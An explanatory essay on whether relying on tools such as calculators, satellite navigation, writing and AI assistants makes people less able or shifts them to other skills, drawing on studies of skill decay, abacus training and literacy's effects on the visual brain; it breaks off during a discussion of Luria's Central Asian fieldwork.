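# Do People Lose Intelligence When They Rely on Powerful Tools, or Practise Different Skills?

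## What it would mean to lose intelligence to a tool

People use objects to do part of their thinking. Writing stores what they would otherwise have to remember, calculators do sums, satellite navigation picks the route, search engines find facts, and AI systems now draft, summarise and solve problems. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. The worry that it weakens the mind is old. Socrates raises it about writing in Plato's *Phaedrus*, and people raise it again when new tools appear. Some researchers hold that people who lean on a tool become less able. Others hold that people get worse at what the tool does and better at other things. Still others think it is a mistake to judge people apart from their tools. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what would count as losing intelligence, and the experiments are hard to interpret without some clarity about the second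 question.

### Four kinds of loss

Suppose a twenty-year-old bookkeeper multiplies 306 by 238 with pencil and paper and gets the right answer, 72,828, in under a minute. She then spends two decades using a calculator, which gives her the same answer in five seconds. When its battery dies one day, she does the multiplication by hand again, takes three minutes, and gets 72,728. She seems to have lost something, but a slower, wrong answer doesn't by itself show what.

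The bookkeeper may have lost knowledge. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines knowledge as information that a person got through instruction, study or other experience and can still retrieve from memory. If she no longer remembers that six times eight is forty-eight, she has lost a piece of knowledge, which she could relearn in a minute from a multiplication table.

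Or she may remember the whole table but have lost some of the skill. Cash and colleagues describe a skill as a learned behaviour, supported by knowledge, that people carry out to do a task well, and they mention arithmetic and flying aeroplanes. Long multiplication takes several steps in the right order, and she gets 72,728 if her only mistake is not carrying a one from the tens to the hundreds.

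A weaker basic cognitive ability would be much worse. Basic abilities are general mental capacities, such as selective attention or working memory (holding and handling information for a few seconds), that people use both to learn skills and to apply them. If twenty years of calculators had shrunk her working memory, she would also have trouble with tasks unrelated to arithmetic, such as following long sentences or remembering a phone number between hearing it and dialling it. People probably mean this kind of loss when they ask whether a tool is making them stupid.

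Finally, she might get a lower score on an intelligence test. Such a test includes many kinds of mental task and compares a person's total with the totals of other people of the same age. The usual scoring sets the average at 100 and puts about two thirds of people between 85 and 115. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others, so psychologists treat the total as a sign of general ability. It is only a sign, though, and it combines different kinds of task. The ten core parts of the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard test, include vocabulary, general knowledge, puzzles, repeating strings of digits, and timed mental arithmetic.

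So the bookkeeper could lose points because she is out of practice at sums. If she fell by one standard deviation on the arithmetic part and stayed level on the other nine, her total would drop by about two points. Her score on the index labelled "working memory" would also fall, even if her working memory had not changed. Gains can mislead in the same way. Training improves people's performance mainly on the cognitive tasks they trained on, which Cash and colleagues take as a reason to think that basic abilities resist change. A changed score is therefore fairly weak evidence about capacity unless performance has also changed on tasks for which the person never used the tool.

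### Offloading and what it leaves behind

Cognitive offloading usually means physical action that changes what information a task requires a person to process, so that the task takes less mental effort. This definition comes from *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016), which gives the examples of tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. A later review of memory research, *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading for retrospective information*, adds the example of a shopping list.

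Nothing in this definition mentions loss. It describes what happens to the demands of a task while someone is doing it, and hardly anyone fears that tilting the head will ruin the ability to rotate images mentally. If offloading does harm, it must do so through something further. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, suggest what that is when they separate offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. A bookkeeper who has done ten thousand long multiplications and reaches for a calculator offloads the task. A ten-year-old who does the same with homework offloads the practice. They press the same keys. (Over twenty years the bookkeeper gives up practice too, of the sort that keeps a skill in repair.)

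It also matters whether one observes people while they use the tool or when they work without it. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes effects *with* a technology, which are changes in what people can do while they work with it, from effects *of* a technology, which are changes that remain when they work without it. The bookkeeper's five-second answer is an effect with the calculator. Her botched pencil sum may be an effect of it, but she is also twenty years older, so one would want to compare her with a colleague of the same age who never took up the calculator.

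Salomon (1990), in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, had already described the effects of computers as lasting, general "residues", and proposed two ways they might arise. A program can make unfamiliar demands that stretch a skill its user already has. Or the user can gradually absorb a way of working that began outside the head, an idea Salomon took from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Both proposals treated the residue as a gain, whereas the present worry about dependence is that it is a loss. The distinction between effects with and effects of a tool applies to losses too. How well someone works with a tool does not establish how well they work without it, or vice versa.

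Salomon and colleagues also argued that both effects depend on how mindfully the person uses the tool. If they are right, calculators don't affect everyone the same way. Two people could use the same machine for twenty years and end up with different abilities, depending on whether they thought about the answers or merely copied them down.

### How a tool changes the task

Whether a calculator makes a bookkeeper better at arithmetic depends on whether we consider what the two can do together or what she now does herself. Donald Norman, the cognitive scientist who introduced the term "cognitive artifact" for objects that store, display or work on information for their users, distinguished these two views in 1991. On the system view, the bookkeeper and calculator together can do more than she could alone, so the calculator seems to amplify her ability. On the personal view, her task has changed.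 Instead of multiplying, she reads two numbers, keys them in and judges whether the result is plausible. Her own ability to multiply is no greater than before.

*The Power of Representation*, a chapter of Norman's *Things That Make Us Smart*, uses two games to show how much a task can change while the problem stays the same. In the first, two players take turns choosing digits from one to nine, never the same digit twice, and the first to hold three digits that add up to 15 wins. Suppose one player has 8, 4 and 5, and the other has 2 and 3 and moves next. Most people have to work through sums to see what to do. But if the players write the nine digits in a square, with 4, 9, 2 in the top row, 3, 5, 7 in the middle and 8, 1, 6 at the bottom, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and the game becomes noughts and crosses. The player to move can now see at a glance that the opponent holds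 two squares of a diagonal and that taking the 6 in the corner will block it. A child can find that move without adding anything up, so playing noughts and crosses gives no practice in addition.

The bookkeeper's multiplication problem also comes from Norman. In Roman numerals it is CCCVI times CCXXXVIII, which is very difficult, though possible, to work out. Norman notes that adding the two numbers is easier in the Roman system, because you can pool the symbols and trade small ones for bigger ones. So the bookkeeper was hardly unaided when she worked with a pencil at twenty, since paper and Arabic numerals already made the multiplication much easier. In practice, "unaided" means "without the tool in question", and where to draw the line is a matter of convention. *Person-plus* (Perkins, 1993) criticises the usual convention, in which schools let students study with texts and encyclopedias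 but test them with pencil and paper, and psychology laboratories often withhold even the pencil. Perkins grants that there is some reason to care what people can do nearly alone. But anyone who reports that a tool has made people worse on their own should say which aids those people still had during the test.

Hutchins (1999), in the encyclopedia entry *Cognitive Artifacts*, argues that a calculator only seems to amplify arithmetic, and that its user is drawing on a different set of skills. Over time, skills that people often use in handling an artifact tend to become highly developed, while skills that the artifact displaces "may atrophy". Hutchins offers no measurements of either effect, and the word "may" leaves open whether displaced skills decline at all. Someone who thinks tools make people less able and someone who thinks people merely shift to other skills could both accept this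 account, but they would disagree about how large each effect is.

### Three things to measure

The bookkeeper's unaided performance is how well she does without the calculator, and her assisted performance is how well she does with it. Her office also has a collective capability, which is what the group can do with its shared knowledge, division of labour and tools, regardless of what any one member can do alone.

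Riva and colleagues make a similar division for AI at work. For individuals, they propose measuring unassisted performance, retention over time, transfer to new tasks and the ability to detect errors. For an organisation, they would check whether know-how passes between teams and survives when staff leave, and whether people still come up with varied solutions. For people and AI together, they would assess joint output, reliability and how well people oversee the system. The organisational measure can include knowledge stored in documents and other artifacts, provided the organisation can access, check and pass it on, but it leaves out the joint performance of people and AI. Collective capability includes both organisational knowledge and joint performance. Riva and colleagues keep the measures apart because a joint system can perform better even as people become less able to supervise or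 replace it, a decline that a firm tracking only output would not notice.

People also disagree about which of these quantities should be called "intelligence", though researchers can measure them without settling that dispute. Salomon and colleagues asked whether intelligence is a property of the individual or of the joint system of person and tool. They offered one view that stresses how much better the partnership performs and another that stresses its lasting effects on the learner. Philosophers who defend the "extended mind", the thesis that some tools are literally part of their users' minds, would favour the first view.

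### A ten-hour week

A small model shows where the facts come in. Its numbers are invented, for illustration only.

Suppose the bookkeeper gets ten hours of mental practice a week, four in arithmetic and six in analysing accounts. Suppose also that each hour adds one point to the skill she practises, and that each skill loses 5 per cent of its level every week. A skill stops changing when its weekly gain equals its weekly loss. For a skill at level *S* with *h* hours of weekly practice, this happens when *h* = 0.05 × *S*, or *S* = 20 × *h*. Her arithmetic therefore settles at 80 and her analysis at 120. The calculator then takes over the four hours of arithmetic. The table gives the levels at which her skills eventually settle.

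| What becomes of the four hours | Points gained per hour | Arithmetic | Analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the calculator | 1 | 80 | 120 |
| None go into other practice | 1 | 0 | 120 |
| Half go into analysis | 1 | 0 | 160 |
| All go into analysis | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| All go into analysis, but software does the hard parts of it | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |

Whether she and her office end up worse off depends on the answers to four questions, which also cover most of the factual disagreement about tools and intelligence.

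In the model, a skill that loses its practice time has to decline. Her arithmetic drops from 80 to about 41 in thirteen weeks and to less than 6 in a year, but only because the model assumes the skill fades by 5 per cent a week. If it faded by half a per cent a week, she would still have about 62 points after a year and might not notice the difference. Only experiments can establish the real rate, and there is no reason to expect the same one for arithmetic, navigation and surgery. She also had the skill to begin with, so her decline is skill decay. A child who gets the calculator first starts at zero and stays there, which is a failure to acquire the skill. The two look alike in the table, but an adult who once knew long multiplication may well relearn it faster than a child can learn it.

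In the model, the two skills are also independent. But if doing less arithmetic weakened her working memory, her analysis would suffer too, however many hours she spent on it. When a gain or loss in one skill spreads to other tasks, psychologists call it near transfer if the tasks are similar and far transfer if they are not. People who fear a general loss of intelligence are worried about far transfer.

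Reallocation means putting freed time or effort into other skills or knowledge, and the claim that people merely practise different things depends on it. Using a calculator doesn't guarantee it. The bookkeeper may go home early instead, which could be an excellent use of the four hours but would leave her analysis at 120.

**Does an hour of practice still build as much skill as before?** In the last row of the table she practises for ten hours a week, as she always did, but her analysis ends up at 100, lower than when she gave it only six, because each hour builds less skill. A record of how she spends her time would not reveal this. Each hour could also build more skill. With half the hours reallocated, a program that explained her mistakes would need to raise the gain from 1 point an hour to 1.25 for her analysis to reach 200.

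A score of 200 points in analysis makes up for 80 in arithmetic and 120 in analysis only if a point of arithmetic is worth the same as a point of analysis. Experiments can show that people have become worse at one skill and better at another, but they don't show how much of a gain in one would make up for a loss in the other.

**Can the group do without the lost skill?** Suppose the office handles 100 invoices a day with calculators. It handled 40 by hand when everyone was in practice, and would handle only 10 by hand now. If the calculators fail on a fraction *f* of days, average output is 100 − 90 × *f*. That stays above the old 40 unless they fail on at least two days out of three, so by this measure the office can safely forget how to multiply.

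This assessment leaves out mistakes. Suppose someone types 2,380 instead of 238, and the calculator shows 728,280. A clerk with a feel for numbers rounds the problem to 300 times 240, expects about 72,000 and checks again. If nobody in the office has that feel any more, the wrong figure goes out even though every calculator is working. The office may need only one or two people who can catch such errors, but it has to know who they are and find a way to train their successors once nobody practises the skill in daily work.

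## The case that reliance makes people less able

The classic statement of this view is a story that Socrates tells in Plato's *Phaedrus*. The Egyptian god Theuth brings his inventions, including writing, to King Thamus. Theuth says writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus answers that inventors are not the people to judge how their inventions will affect users, and that writing will have the opposite effect.

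Thamus predicts that people who learn to write will become forgetful, because they will trust written marks and stop practising their memory. This is a claim about unaided performance. He calls writing an elixir "not of memory, but of reminding". He also predicts that pupils will read a great deal without instruction and acquire "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom". Other people will then mistake what these pupils can produce with books for what they understand.

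Socrates allows that writing is useful for reminding people who already know the subject, and he thinks it reasonable to store up notes against the forgetfulness of old age. The danger is greatest for people who read a text before they understand the subject, which is close to the modern worry that people will fail to acquire a skill. He also complains that a text only repeats itself when questioned. That complaint doesn't apply to AI chatbots, which answer follow-up questions, but the prediction about practice still does, because someone can question a chatbot for hours and remember none of the answers.

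### Carr on search and concentration

In *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (2008), the technology writer Nicholas Carr made a broader charge than Thamus. He thought that years of searching and browsing online had damaged his ability to concentrate, which is a basic cognitive ability and not just a skill. He said his attention now drifted after two or three pages of a book. Friends described similar problems, and a pathologist who blogged about medical computing said he could no longer read *War and Peace* and skimmed even blog posts of more than a few paragraphs.

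Carr admitted that anecdotes don't prove much, and turned to a University College London study of the computer logs of two research sites, one of them run by the British Library. Visitors typically read no more than a page or two of an article or book before leaving for another site, and they rarely came back. But the logs don't show whether these visitors had lost the ability to concentrate, because readers with good concentration would leave the same traces if they were checking which articles to read in full. A better test would give heavy and light internet users the same long printed text and compare how well they followed it. Carr reported no such test, and wrote that the long-term experiments were still to come.

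Carr's mechanism also differs from disuse. He argued that the adult brain adapts to whatever its owner repeatedly does, and people who browse for hours every day are practising jumping between short passages. He added that companies which earn money from clicks have little reason to encourage slow reading. So a reader might acquire a new habit that interferes with an old skill. The example of the bookkeeper's ten-hour week doesn't allow for this, because it treats her skills as independent. But the brain's plasticity supports Carr's argument less than it seems to, since a brain that can adapt to skimming can presumably adapt back.

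### How a skill could decline without anyone noticing

A more careful version of the argument is about particular skills rather than concentration in general. On this view, practice builds a skill and effortful recall keeps it available, but a tool removes both, and its user doesn't notice the loss because the work still comes out well.

The claim about practice is the least controversial. Children first add by counting on their fingers, and after enough practice they remember the answers. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, but they also point out that practice tends to explain only 0 to 20 per cent of the variation in performance, depending on the field. People start at different levels and learn at different speeds. However, this figure is about differences between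 people, so almost everyone could still get worse when they stop practising.

The claim about recall comes from the "new theory of disuse", which the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork published in 1992. According to the Bjork Lab at the University of California, Los Angeles, a memory has a storage strength, which is how well you have learned it, and a retrieval strength, which is how easily you can recall it now. Your current address is high in both. The address of a friend you visited for the first time this afternoon has high retrieval strength but low storage strength, so you will probably forget it within a few days. Your childhood address may have low retrieval strength but high storage strength, so you can't recall it but would relearn it very quickly.

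Recalling something makes it easier to recall later, often more so than studying it again, and people learn most when recall is difficult but still possible. A bookkeeper who struggles briefly to remember seven times eight, and succeeds, strengthens the memory. If she reads 56 off a calculator instead, she gets at best the weaker benefit of studying it again, and she may not even notice the number.

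The Bjorks' theory supports the argument less than its name suggests. In 1914, Edward Thorndike proposed a "law of disuse", which held that memories fade unless people use them. The encyclopedia entry *Interference and Forgetting* says this law fits most people's intuitions but proved "entirely inadequate" as a theory. The Bjorks held instead that people lose access to one thing because they learn and practise others. Matuschak quotes their claim in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition* and notes that they gave no empirical support for it there. If they were right, the bookkeeper's multiplication tables became hard to recall partly because she was learning tax codes. This resembles the view that tool users merely shift to other skills.

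The theory also gives reason to expect that adults can relearn a lost skill faster than children can learn it for the first time. But faster relearning doesn't help a surgeon who needs the skill immediately.

Macnamara and colleagues add that people may not notice their skills declining. A surgeon who stops operating knows that she is out of practice. If she instead operates every week with an AI assistant, she still does the task but no longer does some of the thinking that used to go into it. Because her operations keep succeeding, she may not ask how she would do without the assistant.

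Good results can hide a large decline in skill. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of every 100 tumours, an AI system finds 90, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 20 per cent of the 10 that the system misses, so they find 98. If her own rate falls to 60, together they still find 96. Her ability has fallen by a quarter, but the clinic misses only two more tumours in every hundred, a change that would take a great many scans to detect. If she accepts whatever the system marks, the clinic finds 90 regardless of her own ability.

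Macnamara and colleagues expect trainees who learn with a good AI assistant to improve quickly and outperform those who learn without one, until they lose the assistant. These trainees may also think they understand more than they do. This can happen without AI too. The Bjork Lab describes pupils who practise one type of mathematics problem for an hour and seem to have mastered it, but do poorly two weeks later. Mixing several types of problem makes the lesson harder but raises later scores. If ease is a poor guide to learning in an ordinary classroom, it is probably a worse one when AI makes the work easier.

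Macnamara and colleagues' argument was theoretical. In 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills, so they relied mainly on evidence from older automation. Pilots who had spent most of their careers flying with autopilot could still scan instruments and handle the controls fairly well, but they had trouble keeping track of the aeroplane's position and recognising instrument failures. Because the pilots' thinking had suffered more than their handling, and AI assistants take over thinking, Macnamara and colleagues expected AI to damage skills more than autopilot had. Cash and colleagues summarise more recent results from school mathematics and colonoscopy, which also suggest that relying on AI weakens skills.

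People can make mistakes with a machine without having lost any skill, though. Macnamara and colleagues distinguish skill decay from complacency, in which users trust a system too much and fail to check it. Complacency ends when the system is taken away. A radiologist who overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing may be as skilled as before, and researchers would have to test her without the software to find out.

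### Tools that people can learn to do without

If lack of practice does the harm, some tools should be harmless or even helpful. In an essay for Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, similarly distinguished between complementary and competitive artifacts. With enough practice, users of complementary artifacts, such as the abacus and the slide rule, can put the object aside and work with a mental version of it. Competitive artifacts, such as mechanical calculators, satellite navigation and machine learning systems, make people more productive while they have them, but without them people are "no better than when we started".

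The abacus is the best example, because researchers have studied what its users do in their heads. Skilled users picture the beads and move them mentally. Frank and Barner's *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* examined children in India who had learned to do this. The results suggest that the children held the image in visual working memory column by column. Interference from language disrupted their sums much less than those of untrained people, as one would expect if the children were picturing beads rather than talking themselves through the steps.

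*Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (Barner, Alvarez and colleagues, 2016) tested whether ordinary pupils could learn to calculate with an imagined abacus. The researchers followed 204 children, aged five to seven at the start, at a school for low-income families in Vadodara, India. For three years, a randomly chosen half had three hours a week of abacus training, first with a physical abacus and increasingly with an imagined one. The other half had three extra hours a week of standard mathematics. By the end, the abacus group was 0.60 standard deviations ahead on the researchers' own arithmetic test, which would put its average pupil above about 73 per cent of the comparison group. On two standardised tests, its lead was only 0.24 and 0.13 standard deviations.

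The size of the benefit is uncertain because the abacus group was already better at some of the mathematics tests before training began. The researchers allowed for this and still found faster improvement on two of their four tests, but they wanted a replication before anyone relied on the numbers. The training produced no lasting improvement in working memory or reasoning. Other studies have reported broader benefits. *Visuospatial working memory of abacus trained and untrained children* (Ansah, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) found better visuospatial memory after training in Ghana, but did not assign children at random. *Abacus Training Affects Math and Task Switching Abilities and Modulates Their Relationships* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2015) randomly assigned 70 children and reported an effect on switching between tasks. Improved arithmetic is the more consistent result, found in five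 of the six studies of children in the review *Cognitive training using the abacus*.

A tool can improve its users' skill more than the same hours of conventional teaching would. The Vadodara trial doesn't show that calculators make their users less skilled, since neither group used them to learn.

### Whether the difference lies in the tool or in its use

In a 2016 essay for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher tried to define Krakauer's terms more exactly. He called an artifact complementary if it improves people's performance and, once they have mastered it, they can do the task at a similar level using a mental equivalent of it. He called an artifact competitive if it improves people's performance while they use it but leaves them "no better (and possibly worse)" once they no longer have it.

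The words in brackets matter. A calculator would count as competitive both for someone who could never multiply 1,237 by 456 mentally, and still can't after ten years of using one, and for someone who once could and now can't, but only the second person has become less able. For a child, though, being no better than before can mean failing to learn the skill.

Danaher also suspected that artifacts lie on a spectrum. He thought that Krakauer's complementary tools were really like the training wheels on a bicycle, which good riders no longer need. But he never outgrows a notepad. He thinks much better with one than without, and doesn't feel that it does his thinking for him. He therefore wanted a separate category for "truly complementary" artifacts. This is a sensible addition, but it means that identifying a harmful tool requires asking both what happens when the tool disappears and what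 its user was doing while they had it.

Salomon and colleagues argued that what people learn from using a tool depends on how mindfully they work. A shopkeeper might use an abacus for forty years without learning to picture the beads. In Vadodara, children with weaker spatial working memory gained no more from the abacus than they would have from ordinary lessons, though other pupils did. Cash and colleagues make the same point about AI. A student can let it submit the answer, study its solution, or ask only for a hint about how to begin, and these uses are likely to have different effects.

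The tool itself also matters. An abacus user has to move the beads in the right order to get a sum, while a calculator user gets the answer without seeing any of the steps. The calculator user can still do the thinking, but has to choose to. "Complementary" and "competitive" therefore best describe how a person works with a tool, though some tools make the competitive way much easier than others. Whether AI is competitive depends partly on what its users do when they are tired and have a deadline.

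### Why AI might be different

Earlier tools took over fairly specific kinds of work. In *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, Pillay (2026) lists notebooks for memory, calculators for computation and maps for navigation, and says that people can now also hand over analysis, idea generation and decision-making to AI. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, similarly describes AI as moving into reasoning and synthesis.

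AI may also be able to do the work that people are usually expected to move on to. A bookkeeper who gives up arithmetic can analyse accounts instead, but AI can analyse them too, as well as draft the report and plan next year's budget. She could supervise the AI, but supervision consists of judging and planning, which AI also does. Pillay notes that people who expect humans to manage AI systems rarely explain why those systems won't take over the managing, or any other new tasks they create. Danaher had earlier raised the possibility that people may have no niche left if technology surpasses them in every cognitive domain.

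People also use judgement to decide when to rely on a tool and whether to believe the result. A bookkeeper using a calculator still makes both decisions herself. If she asks an AI system which figures need checking, and then accepts its assessment of its own work, she gives up the practice she needs to notice problems. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told Pillay that we are "killing the path to become an expert" while assuming that experts will be around to operate these systems.

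I think this is the strongest part of the case, but it doesn't show that people lose ability. People still run although cars are faster, and schools can make pupils write essays that a machine would write better. A tool's generality removes the practical reason to do the work oneself. In Pillay's article, Sam Gilbert, a cognition researcher at University College London, accepts that technology distorts incentives but doubts that it changes basic human abilities. He argues that maps reduced people's incentive to memorise routes but left their capacity to do so intact.

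Gilbert also points out that people said much the same about Google and television, and that anyone who says it again needs a good argument for why this time is different. In an older example from Carr's essay, the fifteenth-century humanist Hieronimo Squarciafico feared that plentiful books would make men less studious. But Carr thought that writing often did have the effects Socrates feared, along with benefits Socrates didn't foresee. Nobody tested people's memories before and after they learned to write, so the survival of civilisation is weak evidence about what happened to unaided recall. Earlier tools also took over one kind of task each, which makes them a poor guide to a tool that takes over many.

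Evidence that AI is different would have to come from following people for years, and both Pillay and Cash and colleagues note that such evidence doesn't exist yet. To gather it, a firm could give AI to a randomly chosen half of its offices now and to the rest in five years. Every year, it would test all staff without AI, both on work that the AI does for them and on mental tasks that nobody hands over. If AI is like a calculator, staff in the early offices should fall behind on the work it does and get better at whatever they now do instead. If they also fell behind on the tasks that nobody hands over, that would count against Gilbert's confidence in basic abilities. The argument from generality could be right even without that result. If it is, staff who move to new work will soon hand that over as well, so the hours they spend on demanding work of their own will keep falling.

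## The case that people shift to other skills

Someone can agree that skills fade without practice and still deny that tools make people less able. On this view, people keep the capacity to do what they no longer practise, as Gilbert argued about maps, and learn other things in the meantime. Cecutti, Chemero and Lee (2021) defended a version of this view for digital technology in *Technology may change cognition without necessarily harming it*. They found no clear evidence that such technology lastingly harms cognitive abilities, but suggested that it may be changing how people usually think.

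### Lasting harm and direct harm

Two of these researchers, Cecutti and Lee, wrote a popular account of the argument, *Your smartphone is not making you dumber*. They say that people who read the experiments as evidence of harm assume that the effects last and that technology acts directly on cognition, whatever a person's motives at the time.

The dispute about lasting effects partly concerns a 2011 experiment in which people remembered fewer statements if they thought a computer had saved the statements than if they thought it had deleted them. In an interview for Nautilus' *Reports of a Baleful Internet Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2021), Cecutti pointed out that nearly all the participants had probably used search engines for years. If that had ruined their memories, he argued, both groups should have struggled, but the people who thought the statements had been deleted remembered more.

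This shows that people can still remember more when they expect to need it, but not that they remember as much as they would have without years of using search engines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that search engines had cut everyone's recall by a fifth. People who expected deletion would remember eight statements instead of ten, and people who expected a saved copy would remember four instead of five. The researchers would still have found the same pattern, because they had no participants who had never used a search engine.

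Motivation may explain why researchers find that smartphones make people do worse on tests of attention, working memory or reasoning. Cecutti and Lee note that people associate their phones with friends, work and entertainment, while laboratory tasks are often dull. They conclude that phones wouldn't impair performance on a task that people found important or engaging. Researchers could check this by paying participants well for correct answers, but Cecutti and Lee mention no such test. Even if they are right about the cause, a student whose phone distracts her for ten years will get less practice at what she was supposed to study.

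The best long-term evidence Cecutti offered was a two-year study of students. Those who used their phones more in class got lower grades, but he told Nautilus that the association was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for factors such as impulsivity, family background and course difficulty. He didn't consider this definitive, and grades are a rough measure of ability.

In 2021, the evidence was weak both for and against lasting harm. In the University of Cincinnati's *Smart technology is not making us dumber* (2021), Chemero went further and called the changes "actually cognitively beneficial". But his examples mostly concern assisted performance, meaning what people can do while they have their devices.

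All three researchers were more worried about children, whose self-control is still developing. Cecutti thought that children could end up with a cognitive deficit if they never learned when to put a device aside, and he didn't want them to rely on a calculator every time. The reassuring part of the argument therefore applies mainly to adults who learned their skills before they got the tool.

### How surroundings change what people learn

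Cecutti and Lee think that people with digital tools put less mental effort into storing information and calculating, and more into turning their questions into a form a device can handle, such as a search phrase, and interpreting the results.

On this view, people learn in the same way with or without a tool, by strengthening the associations they use. A driver who finds her own way to work learns to turn left at the church. If she follows satellite navigation instead, she may never notice the church, but she gets better at matching the arrow on the screen to the junction ahead.

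A simple textbook model of learning makes the claim more exact. Let *V* be the strength of an association, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each use closes a fixed fraction *a* of the gap between *V* and 1. Starting from 0, *V* = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ after *n* uses. If *a* is 0.2, ten trips raise *V* for "left at the church" to about 0.89. For the driver who follows the arrow, *V* stays at 0. If she then switches the device off and her *a* is still 0.2, she will also reach about 0.89 after ten trips. If years of following arrows had lowered her *a* to 0.1, she would reach only about 0.65.

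People who say the mind keeps its capacity are in effect claiming that tools change which associations people use without changing *a*. To test this, a researcher would need to take drivers with and without a history of satellite navigation to a town that none of them knew, remove the devices, and see how quickly they learned their way around. Asking drivers about their home town can't test the claim, because it measures what they have already learned.

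Even that result would be hard to interpret. Learning a route depends partly on acquired habits, such as picking out landmarks or glancing back at a junction to see how it will look on the return journey. A driver who had lost those habits would be slow to learn a new town even if she could learn a language or a card game as quickly as ever.

### Reading and the visual brain

Learning to read is probably the best-studied example of a cultural invention changing what the brain does. *Let's face it* (Ventura, 2014) explains that writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a brain system devoted to reading to have evolved. Yet readers of any writing system have a small region on the underside of the left visual cortex, called the visual word form area, that responds strongly to written words.

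The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that reading reuses cortex previously used for other visual tasks, which they called neuronal recycling. In a review of studies of illiterate people, Dehaene, Cohen and colleagues (2015) concluded that learning to read makes a region in the left hemisphere respond more to written characters, while responses to faces shift towards the right hemisphere.

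This raised the possibility that people get worse at recognising faces as they learn to read. In a lecture on how tools affect thought, *On ‘Technologies of the Intellect’* (2020), the anthropologist Stephen Levinson held that the word area develops at the expense of a neighbouring area for telling faces apart. But a shift of face processing to the other hemisphere isn't necessarily a loss. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* describes a theory on which words and faces both need cortex that handles fine visual detail. Words also need to be near the language areas, which are usually on the left, so faces end up more on the right.

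Comparisons of people with different levels of literacy have mostly not found that learning to read weakens the brain's response to other things people see. Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, scanned people who ranged from completely illiterate to highly literate. Better readers had stronger responses to non-text images in early visual areas, and the area that responded to things other than text was no smaller. Falk Huettig, one of the researchers, described the word area as "overlaid" on its neighbours, which keep their old responses (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*).

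Behavioural tests matter more than brain scans here because they measure how well people recognise faces. *Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?* compared 97 literate, barely literate and illiterate people from the same socioeconomic background. The better readers were better at recognising objects, even after the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability and familiarity with tests. *Literacy acquisition facilitates inversion effects for faces* reports that literate adults also differ more than illiterate adults in how they handle upright and upside-down faces. Psychologists take this difference as a sign that people see how the features of a face fit together. People who never learned to read may differ from readers in ways that no adjustment captures, but if reading seriously harmed face recognition, these studies should have found at least a hint of it.

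In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times, starting before their first year of school. Eight of the children developed a clear word area within two to four months of starting school. The cortex it occupied had previously responded weakly to pictures of tools and hardly at all to faces, and it kept these preferences as its response to words grew. The researchers therefore revised the theory, proposing that a new skill develops in cortex without a strong specialism and leaves established responses intact.

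Ten children is a small sample, and children change in many ways during a year at school. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, addressed the second problem by randomly assigning five-year-olds to 30 hours of teaching over two weeks, in either letters or spoken language. The two groups' brain responses changed in different ways. Among the children taught letters, those whose response to words grew more also tended to show more growth in their response to faces, with a correlation of 0.48. If words were displacing faces, that correlation should have been negative. However, two weeks was too short to produce a distinct preference for words, so words could still displace faces later.

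There is better evidence that reading displaces the brain's responses to limbs than that it displaces responses to faces. *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* (Cohnen, Kahler and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 children aged ten to twelve with 20 adults. In the left hemisphere, one region that responds to pictures of hands and arms averaged 718 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) in the children and 357 in the adults. Nearby cortex responded more to made-up words in the adults. An earlier study followed children as they grew up and directly linked the decline in responses to limbs in a different region to the growth in responses to words. Cohnen and colleagues also note that young children look more at hands and adults look more at text, so these changes are what one would expect if the brain specialises in whatever a person attends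 to. Nobody knows whether adults are any worse at reading gestures as a result.

These findings fit the view that minds can take on new skills without losing their general capacity, but they leave a large gap as evidence about tools. A child who learns to read still has to recognise faces all day, so she keeps practising that skill, whereas a driver who uses satellite navigation gives up most of the practice she needs to find her own way. Reading therefore shows that a new skill need not crowd out an old one that people still use, but it is little evidence about skills they have stopped using.

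Writing does take over one skill, memory, as Thamus complained, and the evidence here is much thinner. Levinson describes the people of Rossel Island, off Papua New Guinea, who perform all-night song cycles of up to 50,000 words and learn them in about ten rehearsals. Children of six or seven can recite their ancestors up to eleven generations back. Levinson suspected that literacy improves working memory but erodes the ability to learn long texts by rote, although he knew of no research on the second point. His own example suggests that literacy alone doesn't erode this ability. Most adults on Rossel had learned to read and write in English at mission schools but had little use for it. They still relied on memory for songs, messages and kinship, which seems to be why they kept the skill.

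### What schooling changed in Central Asia and Liberia

The other main case is about how people classify things. In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia, where the government was collectivising farms and opening schools. In one task he showed them a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which one didn't belong. People with some schooling usually removed the log, because the other three are tools. Unschooled farmers tended to keep the log, because a saw and a hatchet are useless without wood. When Luria suggested that the other three were all tools, some replied that you would still need something to cut.

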